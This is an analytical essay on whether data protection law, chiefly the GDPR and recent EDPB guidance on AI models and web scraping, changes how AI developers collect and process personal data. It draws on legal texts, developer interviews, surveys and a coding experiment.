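# Do Privacy Laws and Standards Change How AI Developers Handle Personal Data?

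## What privacy law asks of AI developers, and how a change in behaviour can be measured

Privacy law, which European lawyers usually call data protection law, sets rules for how organisations collect, use, keep and delete information about people. The best-known example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It has applied across the European Union since May 2018, and many other countries have copied parts of it. The GDPR covers personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable living person, even if anyone can read it on the web. Each EU country has a data protection authority, such as Italy's Garante or Ireland's Data Protection Commission, to enforce the regulation. The authorities sit together on the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which publishes joint interpretations of it.

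These rules apply to AI developers because much of the text they use concerns real people. Companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, on text that automated programs copy from the web ("scraping") and often on what users type. Legislators wrote the GDPR before chatbots of this kind existed, and lawyers still argue about how its duties apply to them. A separate, empirical question is whether the rules change what developers do with the data or mainly what they write about it. Answering it requires knowing what the law requires at each step and having a way to distinguish changes in the data from changes in the documents that describe it.

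### One forum post, from scraping to deletion

Suppose a woman posts on a public web forum, under her own name, that she has multiple sclerosis. Years later, an AI company's crawler reaches the page.

The company's duties start before the crawler runs. It must state what it wants the data for, under the principle of purpose limitation. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) told authorities to expect some detail here, such as the type of model, its expected functions and whether the company plans to sell it. If the processing is likely to put people at high risk, the company must first write a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). Article 25 of the GDPR, on data protection by design, requires it to build in safeguards from the start. It also needs a legal basis, one of the six grounds in Article 6 that make processing lawful. A company that copies millions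 of pages cannot ask for consent, the most familiar ground, because it has no contact with the people on them. Most developers therefore rely on legitimate interests, which allows processing without consent if it is necessary and the person's interests do not outweigh it.

The illness is a harder problem because Article 9 prohibits processing health data, along with data on ethnic origin, political opinions, sexual orientation and a few other subjects, unless an exception applies. One exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public", but the data's appearing on a publicly readable page is not enough. As the EDPB notes, the EU's Court of Justice asks whether the person meant, by a clear affirmative act, to make the information available to the general public. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court also held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and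 the two can't be separated, the prohibition covers all of it if even one item is sensitive and no exception applies. Read literally, that ruling would prohibit almost any broad crawl of the web.

Article 14 also requires a company that got the woman's data from somewhere else to inform her, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft that the board put out for consultation in July 2026, gives two examples. PPC Land's trade-press account, *EDPB blocks AI firms from using consent as an excuse to scrape* (2026), describes both. In the first, a developer gathers twenty years of social media and forum posts without direct identifiers and need not write to each author. In the second, a developer fine-tunes a model (trains an existing one further) on two years of discussion in a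 closed group of 5,000 people, with names and email addresses attached, and must write to them. The woman's post falls somewhere between the two, since it carries a name but probably no email address.

Once the company has the pages, it filters them. Data minimisation requires it to keep only the personal data it needs for its purpose. Software that looks for fixed patterns will find a telephone number but miss a post in which somebody mentions her illness, so a company can filter conscientiously and still train on that post.

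Training adjusts the model's millions or billions of numerical weights in response to the text of the post. The model keeps no record of the post that an engineer could look up, though it sometimes memorises passages closely enough for a user to extract them. Data protection by design applies to the choices developers make at this stage. The EDPB suggests replacing real names in the training set with fake ones, which in this case would keep the medical content but remove its link to the woman. It also points authorities to differential privacy, a training method that mathematically limits how much any one person's data can affect the resulting model.

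The GDPR may still apply to a model after its developer releases it. If the weights still hold personal data, a second company that puts the model into its own product should check whether the developer trained it lawfully, and check more thoroughly where the risks are greater. User chats bring in new data, which needs its own legal basis and notice. If a user asks the chatbot about her symptoms, the European Data Protection Board considers it relevant whether the company uses her words only to tailor its answers to her or to improve the model for every customer.

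When she finally learns about the training, she writes to the company. Because the company relies on legitimate interests, Article 21 gives her a right to object on grounds relating to her particular situation, and the company must stop unless it can show compelling reasons to continue. Article 17 gives her a right to erasure under certain conditions. Deleting her post from a stored dataset is routine if the company can find it. But in the draft guidelines, as PPC Land quotes them, the EDPB concedes that personal data "cannot be easily deleted" from a trained model. It treats machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular data without retraining from the start, as a future possibility. Her rights are therefore most useful before training, when she is least likely to know she has reason to use them. As one remedy, the EDPB suggests a reasonable waiting period between collecting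 a dataset and using it.

### The legitimate interests test

To rely on this legal basis, a company has to pass a three-step test, and the EDPB expects it to document each step.

The first condition is that the interest must be lawful, clearly and precisely articulated, and real rather than speculative. Developing a chatbot to assist users and detecting fraud both qualify. Few developers will fail this condition. According to PPC Land, the 2026 draft even allows the maker of a general-purpose model with no settled use to cite the broader objective of developing it, such as a commercial or scientific one.

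The second step is necessity. The processing must serve the purpose, and there must be no less intrusive way of achieving it reasonably available. If a model that uses no personal data would be just as effective, using personal data is unnecessary and the developer cannot rely on this legal basis. The amount of data also matters, and in the draft the board writes that narrower collection criteria, which keep the crawler off "a wide part of the internet", may be crucial at this step. Such limits are hard to reconcile with how developers build general-purpose models, whose abilities depend on very large and varied text collections, but the draft does not forbid large collections as such.

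The last step is to weigh the company's interest against the person's interests and rights. The EDPB lists the factors to consider, which are how private the data are, how many people the collection affects, the possible consequences for them, and whether they could reasonably expect this use. Mentioning AI training in a privacy policy does not by itself create such an expectation. If the person's interests and rights outweigh the company's interest, the company can add mitigating measures and weigh them again, but measures that the GDPR already requires do not count.

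Two examples in the draft, again from PPC Land's account, mark the outer limits. A company that collects public voice recordings to build a voice generator, and adds no safeguards against misuse, cannot rely on legitimate interests. A company that builds a text system will generally pass if it does all of the following:

- uses only freely accessible sources where people manifestly made the content public;
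- leaves out copyrighted material;
- guards against memorisation;
- names its sources in a public policy.

Most developers fall between the two. The company runs the test on itself, and an authority may review the result years later, case by case. The test reliably produces a written assessment. Whether it also leads to a smaller or cleaner dataset depends on how honestly the company answers the second step and how likely it thinks a review is.

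### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so a developer whose model counts as anonymous avoids most of the duties that would otherwise apply when the model is used. In September 2024, Ireland's data protection authority asked the EDPB when a model counts as anonymous, and the board answered that December in Opinion 28/2024.

The EDPB answered that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. To count as anonymous, a model must carry an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from it, or obtain such data by querying it, whether on purpose or by accident. The EDPB applies this standard to "any data subject", so a model could fail because it memorised one person's address. Authorities must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely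 to use, taking into account cost, time and available technology. A model may therefore pass when only employees can use it, even if it would fail when open to the public. Some models fail because they are designed to reproduce personal data, such as one that a company fine-tunes on a person's recordings to imitate their voice.

The board wants some technical evidence. Authorities should look at how the developer chose sources, filtered data, trained the model and tested it against known attacks. Passing such tests is evidence of resistance only to the attacks the developer tried. Much of the other evidence is paperwork, including DPIAs, advice from the developer's data protection officer, audit reports, threat models and test records. If an authority cannot confirm from these that the anonymisation worked, it may conclude that the developer has broken its duty to be able to demonstrate compliance,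 known as accountability, even if the model is well protected.

The EDPB also addressed models that were trained unlawfully. An authority can fine the company or order it to erase some or all of the dataset, or even the model, if that is proportionate. But if the company then makes the model truly anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to the model's later operation, so the original breach should not affect whether that operation is lawful. A critic could call this a way to launder data. It also gives developers one of the few direct legal rewards for making a technical change to a model.

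### The July 2026 draft on web scraping

Opinion 28/2024 lists factors that authorities might consider, while the draft guidelines are closer to instructions for developers. The guidelines cover private companies that scrape the web to train generative AI, hire someone to scrape for them, or reuse a dataset that another organisation scraped. A developer that hires a scraper and gives it documented instructions remains the controller. A developer that buys a ready-made dataset is responsible for how it uses the data.

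For data minimisation the EDPB lists measures by stage. Before collection, a developer could:

- consider synthetic data (artificial records) in place of personal data;
- define precise collection criteria, and map and inventory the data;
- filter out whole categories, with bank transactions and location data as PPC Land's examples from the text;
- skip websites that by their nature hold certain kinds of data, such as platforms used mainly by minors;
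- skip websites that clearly oppose scraping, for instance through robots.txt, a file in which a site tells crawlers which pages to leave alone.

After collecting data, developers can use pattern-based filters to remove items like social security numbers and, where feasible, substitute synthetic data or anonymise or pseudonymise the data (pseudonymising means swapping names for codes). To protect accuracy, the board recommends using reliable sources, adding timestamps and validating the data before training. Developers can also help their case in the balancing test by offering an opt-out, publishing and updating a list of scraped sources, scraping only pages that need no login, and taking steps against memorisation.

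For sensitive data such as the forum post, the EDPB relies on a 2019 ruling about search engines, *GC and Others*. The Court of Justice held that the Article 9 prohibition binds a search engine operator within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". By analogy, a developer that collects health data incidentally may avoid a breach if it filters beforehand, deletes what it later identifies, tests the model for leaks and monitors outputs after release. IAPP's *EDPB discusses focuses in draft anonymization, AI web scraping guidelines* quotes Le Grand, an EDPB official, as saying that no safeguard gives complete assurance against collecting such data. A developer that deliberately scrapes a patients' forum to build a medical chatbot cannot rely on the analogy and would need an exception under Article 9.

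Law firms and scraping companies have objected to the draft for different reasons. Privacy World's *Regulating the irreversible* (2026), a legal commentary, praises the board for being candid about what controllers cannot know and what models cannot unlearn, but argues that the requirements do not always account for those limits. Zyte's *Why Europe’s new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark*, from a company that sells scraping tools, criticises the legal weight the draft would give to robots.txt and similar signals. The consultation closed on 30 October 2026. Until the board adopts a final version, a developer that ignores the draft breaks the law only where the GDPR already requires the measure.

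### The United States, and the unfinished EU reform

Roughly twenty US states have general privacy statutes. Unlike the GDPR, most of them let a company collect personal data without first showing a legal basis, then give residents rights to see it, delete it or opt out of its sale. The best known, California's Consumer Privacy Act, excludes much of what people make publicly available from its definition of personal information. Its deletion right covers only data that a business collected from the consumer, so the forum post would probably fall outside both the definition and the deletion right. A 2024 amendment clarified that personal information can exist inside an AI system capable of outputting it, but the GDPR remains much more demanding for scraped text.

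In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify several EU digital laws. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* describes two provisions aimed at AI. A new Article 88c would confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interests to build and run AI systems, and a new Article 9(2)(k) would create an exception for sensitive data that ends up in training sets. The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, which would have taken some pseudonymised records outside the GDPR. *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* reports that in February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, opposed the new definition and saw no need for a separate AI provision on legitimate interests.

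The member states agreed their position in the Council on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they kept the existing definition and added safeguards under which companies could use sensitive data in AI training. In April they had still opposed Article 88c, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Rudl writes in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that the October text would allow training based on legitimate interests under Article 6, with a right to object. Rudl expects Parliament's position in February 2027. Negotiations between the institutions will follow, so none of these changes is law.

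The Digital Omnibus on AI amends the AI Act, the EU's separate product-safety law for AI systems. Parliament approved it in June 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and it has been in force since July. It simplifies compliance with the AI Act and bans "nudifier" apps. The GDPR reform is a separate measure with a similar name, so dating a change in developers' privacy practice to "the Omnibus" is ambiguous unless the measure is specified.

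### Three levels of change

A company can respond to privacy laws and standards at three levels. Documentary change means new texts and notices, such as a paragraph in the privacy policy saying that the company scrapes public forums. Procedural change means new reviews and roles, such as a rule that a privacy officer must approve each new source before the crawler visits it. Technical change alters the data, the code or the model itself, for example by replacing the names in forum posts before training.

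In the woman's case, only the last of these examples is sure to change what happens to her post. The approval rule helps her if the officer sometimes refuses. The new paragraph doesn't change how her data is handled, though she may learn from it how to object. Documentary change still matters, because accountability and transparency are legal duties that a company fulfils largely by writing things down. It is also the easiest level for outsiders to see. Anyone can compare two versions of a privacy policy, but procedures are mostly visible to insiders, and detecting technical change often requires access to a dataset or demanding tests of a model. The evidence is therefore concentrated on documentary change, whatever developers are doing at the other levels.

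### The missing comparison

Suppose a researcher does find a technical change. To credit the law, one would want to know what the developer would have done without it. The usual method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change among those the law covers with the change among similar others it does not cover:

effect = (covered after − covered before) − (uncovered after − uncovered before)

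In an invented example, developers covered by the GDPR cut the telephone numbers in their training data from 50 to 20 per thousand documents, while developers outside it cut theirs from 50 to 30. The formula gives −30 − (−20) = −10. Whether that is the law's true effect depends on why the developers outside the GDPR made their cut, which these figures don't show. If copyright suits or customers caused a fall of 20 in both groups, −10 is correct. If the developers outside the GDPR copied the filters that Europe had forced on their competitors, the law's true effect on the covered developers was −30, and the method has missed two thirds of it.

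The second explanation is quite plausible for AI. A company that offers a chatbot in Europe comes under the GDPR wherever its offices are, and the large developers sell almost everywhere. Training one model for the whole world is cheaper than training a separate one for Europe. Developers also share datasets and filtering code, so a practice adopted for European reasons can spread to firms with no European users. Researchers also lack a clean baseline from before the law, because the GDPR had applied for more than four years when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

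Measurement is harder still because most leading developers do not publish their training data. The quantity in the formula is therefore usually unknown for both groups, and researchers have to rely on what they can extract from a model or what the company reports about itself.

Developers also respond to other pressures. Business customers put privacy terms in their contracts and ask for certificates under privacy standards. Since 2020, Apple has required app makers to declare what data they collect. The effect of copyright may be the hardest to separate from that of privacy law, because both affect the same files. Zyte points out that website owners already use robots.txt to opt out of scraping on copyright grounds, so a developer whose crawler obeys it may be responding to a privacy regulator, a publisher's lawyers or both. Some privacy measures are also good engineering. The EDPB counts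 regularisation, a standard technique that stops a model from fitting its training examples too closely, in a developer's favour. Developers used it long before the GDPR because it makes models more accurate.

Researchers come closest to a fair comparison when one company treats users in different countries differently on the same day, or changes a practice within days of a regulator's order. Companies do both, but in these cases outsiders can usually observe a setting, a notice or a blocked service, and seldom the training data.

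## What developers say in interviews and surveys

Several groups of researchers have asked people who build AI systems whether privacy law affects their work. These developers know details that outsiders seldom see, such as which files went into a training run and what a filter removed beforehand. Most of the studies are small, and the researchers often found participants through personal contacts, LinkedIn or freelance sites, so a count such as 14 out of 25 is a poor guide to how common a view is across the industry.

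Developers can also be sincerely wrong about their own code. This is a real danger, since most of the code that 30 professionals wrote for *Sorry for bugging you so much* (Horstmann, Hong and colleagues, 2025) did not comply with the GDPR. Interviews are more useful for learning why developers act as they do and what gets in their way.

### Safeguards that developers know and safeguards that they use

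Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2025), in *We are not Future-ready*, interviewed 25 AI developers, all but one in Europe, between June and August 2024. Fourteen worked directly on AI systems and eleven added AI features to other products. The researchers first asked the developers to name privacy safeguards, then showed them a list of 19 with short definitions. After the interview, they asked the developers to mark each safeguard as unknown, known, considered or used. Google partly funded the work and employed three of the six authors.

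The developers knew of most of the safeguards but rarely reported using any beyond basic methods such as anonymisation and data cleaning. Few could give a concrete example of a more advanced method, such as differential privacy, in current use. Their comments help explain why. The numbers below refer to developers who commented on a method in some detail, whether or not they had used it.

| Safeguard | Commented (of 25) | What they thought of it |
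|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | 15 | Widely used for training and helpful with medical data, but it comes from real records and carries no guarantee |
| Data cleaning (removing sensitive details before training) | 11 | Seven thought it essential; others found it harder than it looks, especially with unstructured data |
| Differential privacy | 9 | Several regarded it as the best available method; hard to balance against accuracy |
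| Federated learning (training on separate machines that share only model updates) | 9 | Familiar, but few had practical experience |
| Machine unlearning | 7 | Interesting, but complex and still unreliable |
| Homomorphic encryption (computing on data that stays encrypted) | 7 | Overwhelmingly negative |
| Anonymisation or pseudonymisation | 6 | Common, and a sensible default; four mentioned limits such as cost and faulty implementation |

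Developers complained that the advanced methods were expensive or slow, or made models less useful. They only occasionally mentioned the law. Some connected careful management of training data with the GDPR, and one favoured federated learning as a way to comply with European rules, especially for medical data. The GDPR gives pseudonymisation and encryption as examples of safeguards, but it doesn't require differential privacy or federated learning. Removing names from a dataset is a step the law recognises, and it costs far less than the advanced methods.

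Seven of the 25 considered data cleaning the most effective safeguard. But a filter that looks for fixed patterns can leave medical details in place, as the forum post example showed. Two developers saw unlearning as a last resort because it is needed only after the harm has happened.

The developers may have shown such wide knowledge partly because they were given a list. Lee, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know If We're Doing Good*, deliberately gave the 35 practitioners they interviewed no such prompt. Those practitioners talked about surveillance, leaks and the identification of users, but not about attacks that reconstruct a model's training data. The two groups differ in other ways, since Lee and colleagues also interviewed designers and user researchers. Still, developers who recognise a risk or a remedy on a list may not think of it unprompted while planning a product.

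### Where privacy work starts and stops

Lee and colleagues' 35 interviewees came from 25 companies, mostly North American and European. All had taken part in privacy discussions about an AI product for consumers, so they were probably more attentive to privacy than their coworkers. Nineteen named compliance with regulations and policies, including the GDPR, as a key reason for doing privacy work. One engineer said of this work that "we don't do it by choice". Nine interviewees mentioned business reasons, such as standing out from competitors or calming worried clients, and five mentioned a personal wish to build responsible AI.

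Some of the pressure reached developers through their employers' own procedures. Interviewees described privacy teams that could reject proposals and reviews they had to pass before using a training dataset. These procedures can also change what a model learns from, since a review can block access to data. Threats from outside the company mattered too. Eight of the ten privacy experts interviewed for *Those things are written by lawyers, and programmers are reading that* (Horstmann, Domiks and colleagues, 2024) named fear of fines as a main motive for getting requirements implemented.

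Six of Lee and colleagues' interviewees said that compliance also held them back from doing more for privacy. When a lead designer argued for stronger privacy, colleagues answered that the product was already compliant, and the conversation ended. A technical lead followed legal and customer requirements but did not impose further limits in grey areas. Seven interviewees described incentives that worked against privacy, and one of them said that colleagues who took extra trouble over it finished less work and were promoted more slowly.

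The law made these companies consider privacy, but for some of them it also set the limit on what they did. One explanation is that outside pressure ends at the legal minimum, and the same companies would do less without the law. That fits the rest of the interviews, in which nineteen people complained of extra engineering costs and one engineer said that the company rewarded staff for delivering as fast as they could. A stronger claim is that legal compliance displaces other reasons for caring about privacy. Five interviewees gave it some support when they said that they did not consider privacy in their own work because another team was responsible for it. Lee and colleagues did not compare these companies with similar ones under no such law, so their study cannot show which explanation is right.

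### From the lawyer's document to the code

Developers who want to comply still have to turn legal phrases into software. Horstmann, Domiks and colleagues studied this step in late 2022 through the freelance site Upwork. They interviewed ten developers, ten team coordinators (such as product owners and project managers) and the ten privacy experts. Most of them worked on ordinary software rather than AI, and they came from 16 countries.

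Nineteen of the 20 developers and experts said that they often dealt with each other through someone in a leading position. In the most common arrangement, an outside expert wrote the requirements, handed them over and was not available for questions. At some companies the two sides exchanged comments on a shared document, and at others they met and talked. Six experts felt that developers saw them as a nuisance. Some developers thought that the experts lacked technical knowledge and that the legal texts were unreadable.

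Developers often confused privacy with security. When the researchers asked about privacy, half of the developers mentioned security measures such as encryption and penetration testing (staged attacks on one's own system). Encryption protects data from thieves, but it doesn't limit how the company itself uses the data. An AI developer could encrypt a collection of medical forum posts and still train a model on all of them.

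The researchers also gave participants sample requirements, including a limit on how long to keep data. Most developers could say how they would meet such requirements, for instance by writing a script that deletes records when the period ends. But a team coordinator pointed out that a deleted form may survive in a backup and return when the company restores that backup. A developer could therefore follow a clearly written requirement in good faith and still keep the data.

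Mistakes of this kind can last because few people look for them. Eight of the ten experts relied on other employees to tell them whether the team had implemented a requirement, and five said they lacked the technical skill to check. Five described no verification process. "It's normally just sent out and then that's it," one said. Four thought a regular audit might pick up problems later. Some coordinators did run tests, such as creating dummy accounts to see whether the software kept unauthorised users out, but there is no equally simple test for whether a model has retained someone's medical history.

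Eighteen of the AI practitioners in Lee and colleagues' study had received company privacy training, which was usually compulsory and often too general to help with their products. Nine found it hard to work out what the rules meant for their particular use of AI. Four could not follow how data moved between their organisations' systems and models, and one of them doubted that anyone knew every model in use. A company that cannot trace its data may struggle to describe its processing correctly in an impact assessment, even if its staff are honest.

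Many developers ask for clearer rules. Fourteen of the 25 developers in Klymenko and colleagues' study raised regulations, standards and guidelines when they discussed what would improve privacy in AI. One wanted "clear direction and clear advice" on what they may and may not do, and another wanted an AI equivalent of the GDPR. The GDPR already applies to personal data in AI systems, so the second request suggests that the developer got little help from it. Developers may not be able to supply the missing rules themselves, since the 25 gave 23 different orders when asked to rank five kinds of privacy risk by urgency.

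Much of the guidance came out after these interviews, so they can't show whether more detailed guidance changes what developers do. The EDPB issued its opinion on AI models a few months after the interviews and its draft guidance on web scraping two years after them. Some of the reasons developers gave for inaction, such as the cost of advanced methods, would remain however clear the rules became.

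### A survey that traces the law's influence

*From Regulation to Engineering* (Ayalon, Toch and colleagues, 2026) used a larger survey to study how the GDPR comes to affect developers' work. It analysed answers collected from 156 US developers between March and June 2020. The results apply only indirectly to today's AI developers, because the participants built many kinds of information systems and answered more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

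The developers rated statements on five-point scales. From these ratings the researchers estimated four scores for each person:

- **GDPR importance:** how much the developer thought the GDPR had mattered, for example by making privacy a more frequent topic at work.
- **Privacy climate:** what the developer thought the employer expected, for example whether management was sincere about protecting users' privacy.
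- **Attitudes:** what the developer believed information systems should do, such as letting users control which data a system collects.
- **Practices:** how often the developer used measures such as anonymising data or restricting access to them.

They then fitted a path model, which is a set of linked equations. Each coefficient estimates how strongly one score goes with another when the other scores in that equation stay the same. The units are standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores are spread. The main results were:

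importance → climate: 0.456

climate → attitudes: 0.414

attitudes → practices: 0.353

importance → practices, directly: 0.695

The first three coefficients form an indirect route from the GDPR to practice. Take a developer who scores one standard deviation above average on importance. The model predicts a climate score 0.456 above average, and hence an attitude score higher by 0.456 × 0.414, or about 0.189. Multiplying by the last link gives the predicted difference in practices:

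0.456 × 0.414 × 0.353 ≈ 0.067

Ayalon and colleagues emphasise this chain, in which the law affects the company's climate, the climate affects attitudes, and attitudes affect practice. The association through this chain is statistically distinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval 0.023 to 0.233), but the direct path, which includes any association that does not run through climate or attitudes, is about ten times as large. The direct path could still run through something left out of the model, such as a compulsory review or a demand from a customer.

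The arrows also don't show which way the influence runs. A developer who already anonymises data may come to think the GDPR is important because it deals with something they do every day. Or something else may explain both answers. Someone who writes software for hospitals probably hears more about privacy law than someone who writes games. They probably also restrict access to data more often, and would do so even if the GDPR had no effect on anybody. Ayalon and colleagues acknowledge that they can draw only limited conclusions about causes from self-reports collected at a single time.

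The score for the GDPR's importance is based partly on whether developers say that their company now collects less personal information and that they have learned new privacy techniques to use at work. These answers are partly reports of changed practice, and the model uses the score to predict practice, so some of the 0.695 may also come from asking about the same thing twice.

The survey also provides little information about legal coverage, which a difference-in-differences comparison would need. Only 45 of the 156 respondents worked for organisations that operated in Europe. The researchers initially controlled for where an organisation operated, but found no significant association with practice and dropped the location variables from the final model. This is a weak test because the European group was so small, and American firms may have copied European practice anyway. Still, a belief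 about the GDPR predicted practice, while location, the closest measure of being subject to the law, did not.

### Company culture and regional law

Prybylo, Haghighi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Privacy Perceptions, Experience, and Behavior of Software Development Teams*, surveyed 362 members of software teams in 23 countries, including developers, product managers and testers. According to Ayalon and colleagues' summary, the study compared company culture with regional regulation and found that culture was the main influence on privacy practices.

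Comparing regions may understate the law's effect, since even an effective law could produce only small differences between them. If a law works partly by changing company culture, as Ayalon and colleagues believe, then some of the effect attributed to culture in the survey comes from the law. A participant's region is also only a rough guide to the rules they work under, because the GDPR can apply to teams outside Europe.

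The two surveys also differ on company culture. In Ayalon and colleagues' model, privacy climate had almost no direct association with practice (0.019) and mattered only through attitudes. Their earlier survey, which did not ask about the law, had found a direct association. They suggest that the legal variable may account for part of climate's apparent effect. Company culture and attention to the law are so closely related that the estimate for either depends on which other variables the model includes.

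Both surveys make it less likely that a statute changes engineering simply by applying in a particular place. Two companies under the same law can handle data differently, depending on whether managers take privacy seriously and who has the authority to say no.

### Do companies collect less data?

Data minimisation is a good test of technical change because it concerns the data themselves. Of the 156 developers in Ayalon and colleagues' study, 55% agreed their company had collected less personal information since the GDPR. Yet 43% said they at least occasionally collected as much as possible in case they needed it later, and 38% said they did not.

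The two figures are compatible. They add up to 98%, so possibly nobody gave both answers. A developer could also truthfully give both if the company had dropped some kinds of data but still gathered everything it thought it could justify. But collecting data in case it proves useful is close to the opposite of minimisation, and over two fifths of the sample admitted to it two years after the GDPR took effect.

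Ayalon and colleagues also removed the question on collecting as much data as possible from the path model, because it describes a practice that harms privacy while the other items describe safeguards. They removed a question about secure hardware as well. The remaining practices were anonymisation, encrypted transmission and two kinds of access restriction. The coefficient of 0.695 therefore mostly concerns how a company protects data it already has, and does not cover how much it collects.

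For *Implementing GDPR* (2024), Zhang, Ebbers and Martin of Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research interviewed nine experts from seven companies six years after the GDPR took effect. The experts said that organisations had become more cautious but that the volume of data had not fallen. They attributed the caution to market and user demands as well as to regulation.

Nine people are too few to settle the matter, and a steady volume of data collection would not prove that the law had failed. Companies have had strong reasons to collect more data each year, especially for AI. If the law kept a company's collection level when it would otherwise have doubled, that would be a large effect, but employees could easily miss it because they compare the present with what they remember, not with what would have happened without the law. Economists who attempted the second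 comparison found that European firms stored less data.

Some of the better interview evidence that privacy rules change technical practice comes from complaints. Seven of the practitioners Lee and colleagues interviewed said that privacy compliance could make models perform worse, because it left them with less or coarser data. A product director described a policy of deleting former customers' records, which left the data scientists without a historical baseline. Another practitioner removed names and telephone numbers by hand from customer service records before training a chatbot. Interviewees have a motive to exaggerate how well they protect privacy. They may also exaggerate the drawbacks of compliance, but a complaint about a specific loss of data is harder to explain if nothing changed.

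### Symbolic compliance

These interviews describe plenty of procedure but uncertain effects on data, a pattern some scholars would expect. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, developed a theory of symbolic compliance from how US employers responded to civil rights law, and the legal scholar Ari Waldman has applied it to privacy.

The theory starts with vague laws, such as a statute that requires companies to protect data by design but doesn't define what counts as doing so. Companies respond with visible measures, such as a privacy officer, a policy, a training course or an assessment form, and people inside the company begin to treat these as compliance itself. If regulators and judges then accept them as proof without asking what happens to the data, the companies have in effect decided what the law means. This can happen without bad faith, since an officer may fill in every form conscientiously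 while the engineers carry on much as before.

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan are more hopeful in *Privacy on the Ground*, their book about privacy managers inside companies. They argue that vague legal duties can give privacy officers more influence. An officer who can't be sure what an active regulator will accept has a reason to ask for more than the text of the law requires, and managers have a reason to listen. On this view, a new role or review is more than symbolic because it brings legal pressure into product decisions.

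The interviews contain evidence for both accounts. The symbolic theory fits the experts who sent out requirements and never learned what happened to them, and the designer whose colleagues treated "compliant" as the end of the discussion. It also fits Prybylo and colleagues' survey. Ayalon and colleagues report that developers at companies with a chief privacy officer were more confident in their company's privacy measures, but that privacy outcomes at those companies were no better. One would expect this if the post mainly reassured people. But companies with riskier data may also be more likely to appoint such an officer, which would hide any improvement the officer made.

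Other testimony is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the theory. Practitioners in Lee and colleagues' study had to pass privacy reviews before they could use certain data, and some lost data they wanted. Six of the ten privacy experts in Horstmann, Domiks and colleagues' study said they often told development teams to stop collecting sensitive data. Not every team will have obeyed, but these experts were trying to change the product, which the paperwork alone would not require.

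Another, simpler explanation for much of the gap between documents and code is that programmers and lawyers misunderstand each other. A developer who encrypts personal data but never deletes it may be trying hard to comply. If misunderstanding is the main problem, clearer instructions and a technical check should fix much of it, but if companies benefit from complying only on paper, they will find ways to satisfy clearer instructions on paper too. The developers' requests for guidance suggest that misunderstanding is the main problem among engineers. The people who set budgets and promotion rules may have different motives, and these studies interviewed few of them.

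Developers also can't tell researchers much about the last step of the theory, because it depends on what regulators and judges accept as proof. In its 2024 opinion on AI models, the EDPB asks for attack tests as well as paperwork, so a policy document alone should not be enough proof.

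## Experiments with developers: coding tasks and compliance notices

Interviews depend on what developers say about their own work. Experimenters can instead give developers a task and read their code, or notify website owners of a privacy violation and check whether they fix it. If they assign people to groups at random, they can attribute differences between the groups to whatever they varied, such as a reminder or a warning letter. But they can't exempt a control group from the GDPR, so these experiments test what makes people act on an existing law and can't show what the same people would do without it.

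### Three privacy problems in a health app

Horstmann, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Sorry for bugging you so much*, brought 30 professional developers into a laboratory in Germany and paid each €315 for up to five hours' work. The developers worked on a prototype health app that lets patients book appointments and share their medical records with doctors. Each developer first did a repair task with no privacy issue, then three tasks that raised privacy issues under the GDPR.

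The researchers randomly divided the developers into three groups of ten. The control group received instructions with no mention of privacy. The researchers asked the second group for privacy-compliant solutions, once at the beginning of the instructions and once at the end. The third group got the same request and could also message a certified data protection officer in a chat window.

One task was to process a user's deletion request. A compliant solution had to delete or anonymise the user's data in both the live database and the app's backups. Deleting or anonymising the live records makes the user disappear from the app, so the job can look finished while the user's data is still in the backups. The developers knew the app made backups because the repair job had been to fix the backup function.

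Twenty-five developers cleared the live database, and three dealt fully with the backups. Three others did part of the work. One cleaned only some tables, one cleaned a single backup and forgot the others, and one anonymised the main record but left the patient's ID elsewhere. One developer deleted every backup, which removed the patient's data but also left everyone else's data without a backup. In interviews afterwards, ten developers said the data in the backups had to be removed, but only two of them had removed it.

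In the other two tasks, too, more developers recognized the privacy problem than addressed it in their code. One task was to write a search function that let doctors see how past patients with a disease had been treated. Without a filter, it would show every doctor the records of every patient. Twenty-eight developers said afterwards that this was wrong, but only six had prevented it. The last task was to write a function that emailed advertisements to all users, which required checking that they had consented. Twenty-two developers mentioned consent in the interviews, but only two had built a check. Neither of them finished the email function, so none of the 13 working versions complied.

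| Group (30 submissions each) | Fully compliant | Partly compliant | "Attempts" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of privacy | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Told to comply | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Told to comply, with an expert on call | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| All groups | 11 | 6 | 17 |

The paper's summary reports 3, 6 and 8 compliant "attempts" out of 30, which include partial solutions. Only 11 of the 90 submissions complied fully, and some of the other 79 were unfinished. Developers produced working code for 58 of the 90 submissions. At most 11 of those complied fully, so at least 47 worked but had a privacy defect.

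Compliance was low in every group, and that finding is more certain than the differences between groups. Fully compliant submissions rose from one to three with a reminder and to seven with an expert available, but two people produced four of those seven. With ten people in each group, different participants could have changed the order of the groups.

### Why developers did not ask the expert

Only four of the ten developers who could consult the expert did so. Three of them produced five of the seven compliant submissions from the group of ten. The six who never asked produced two compliant submissions out of 18, about the same rate as the group that had a reminder but no expert.

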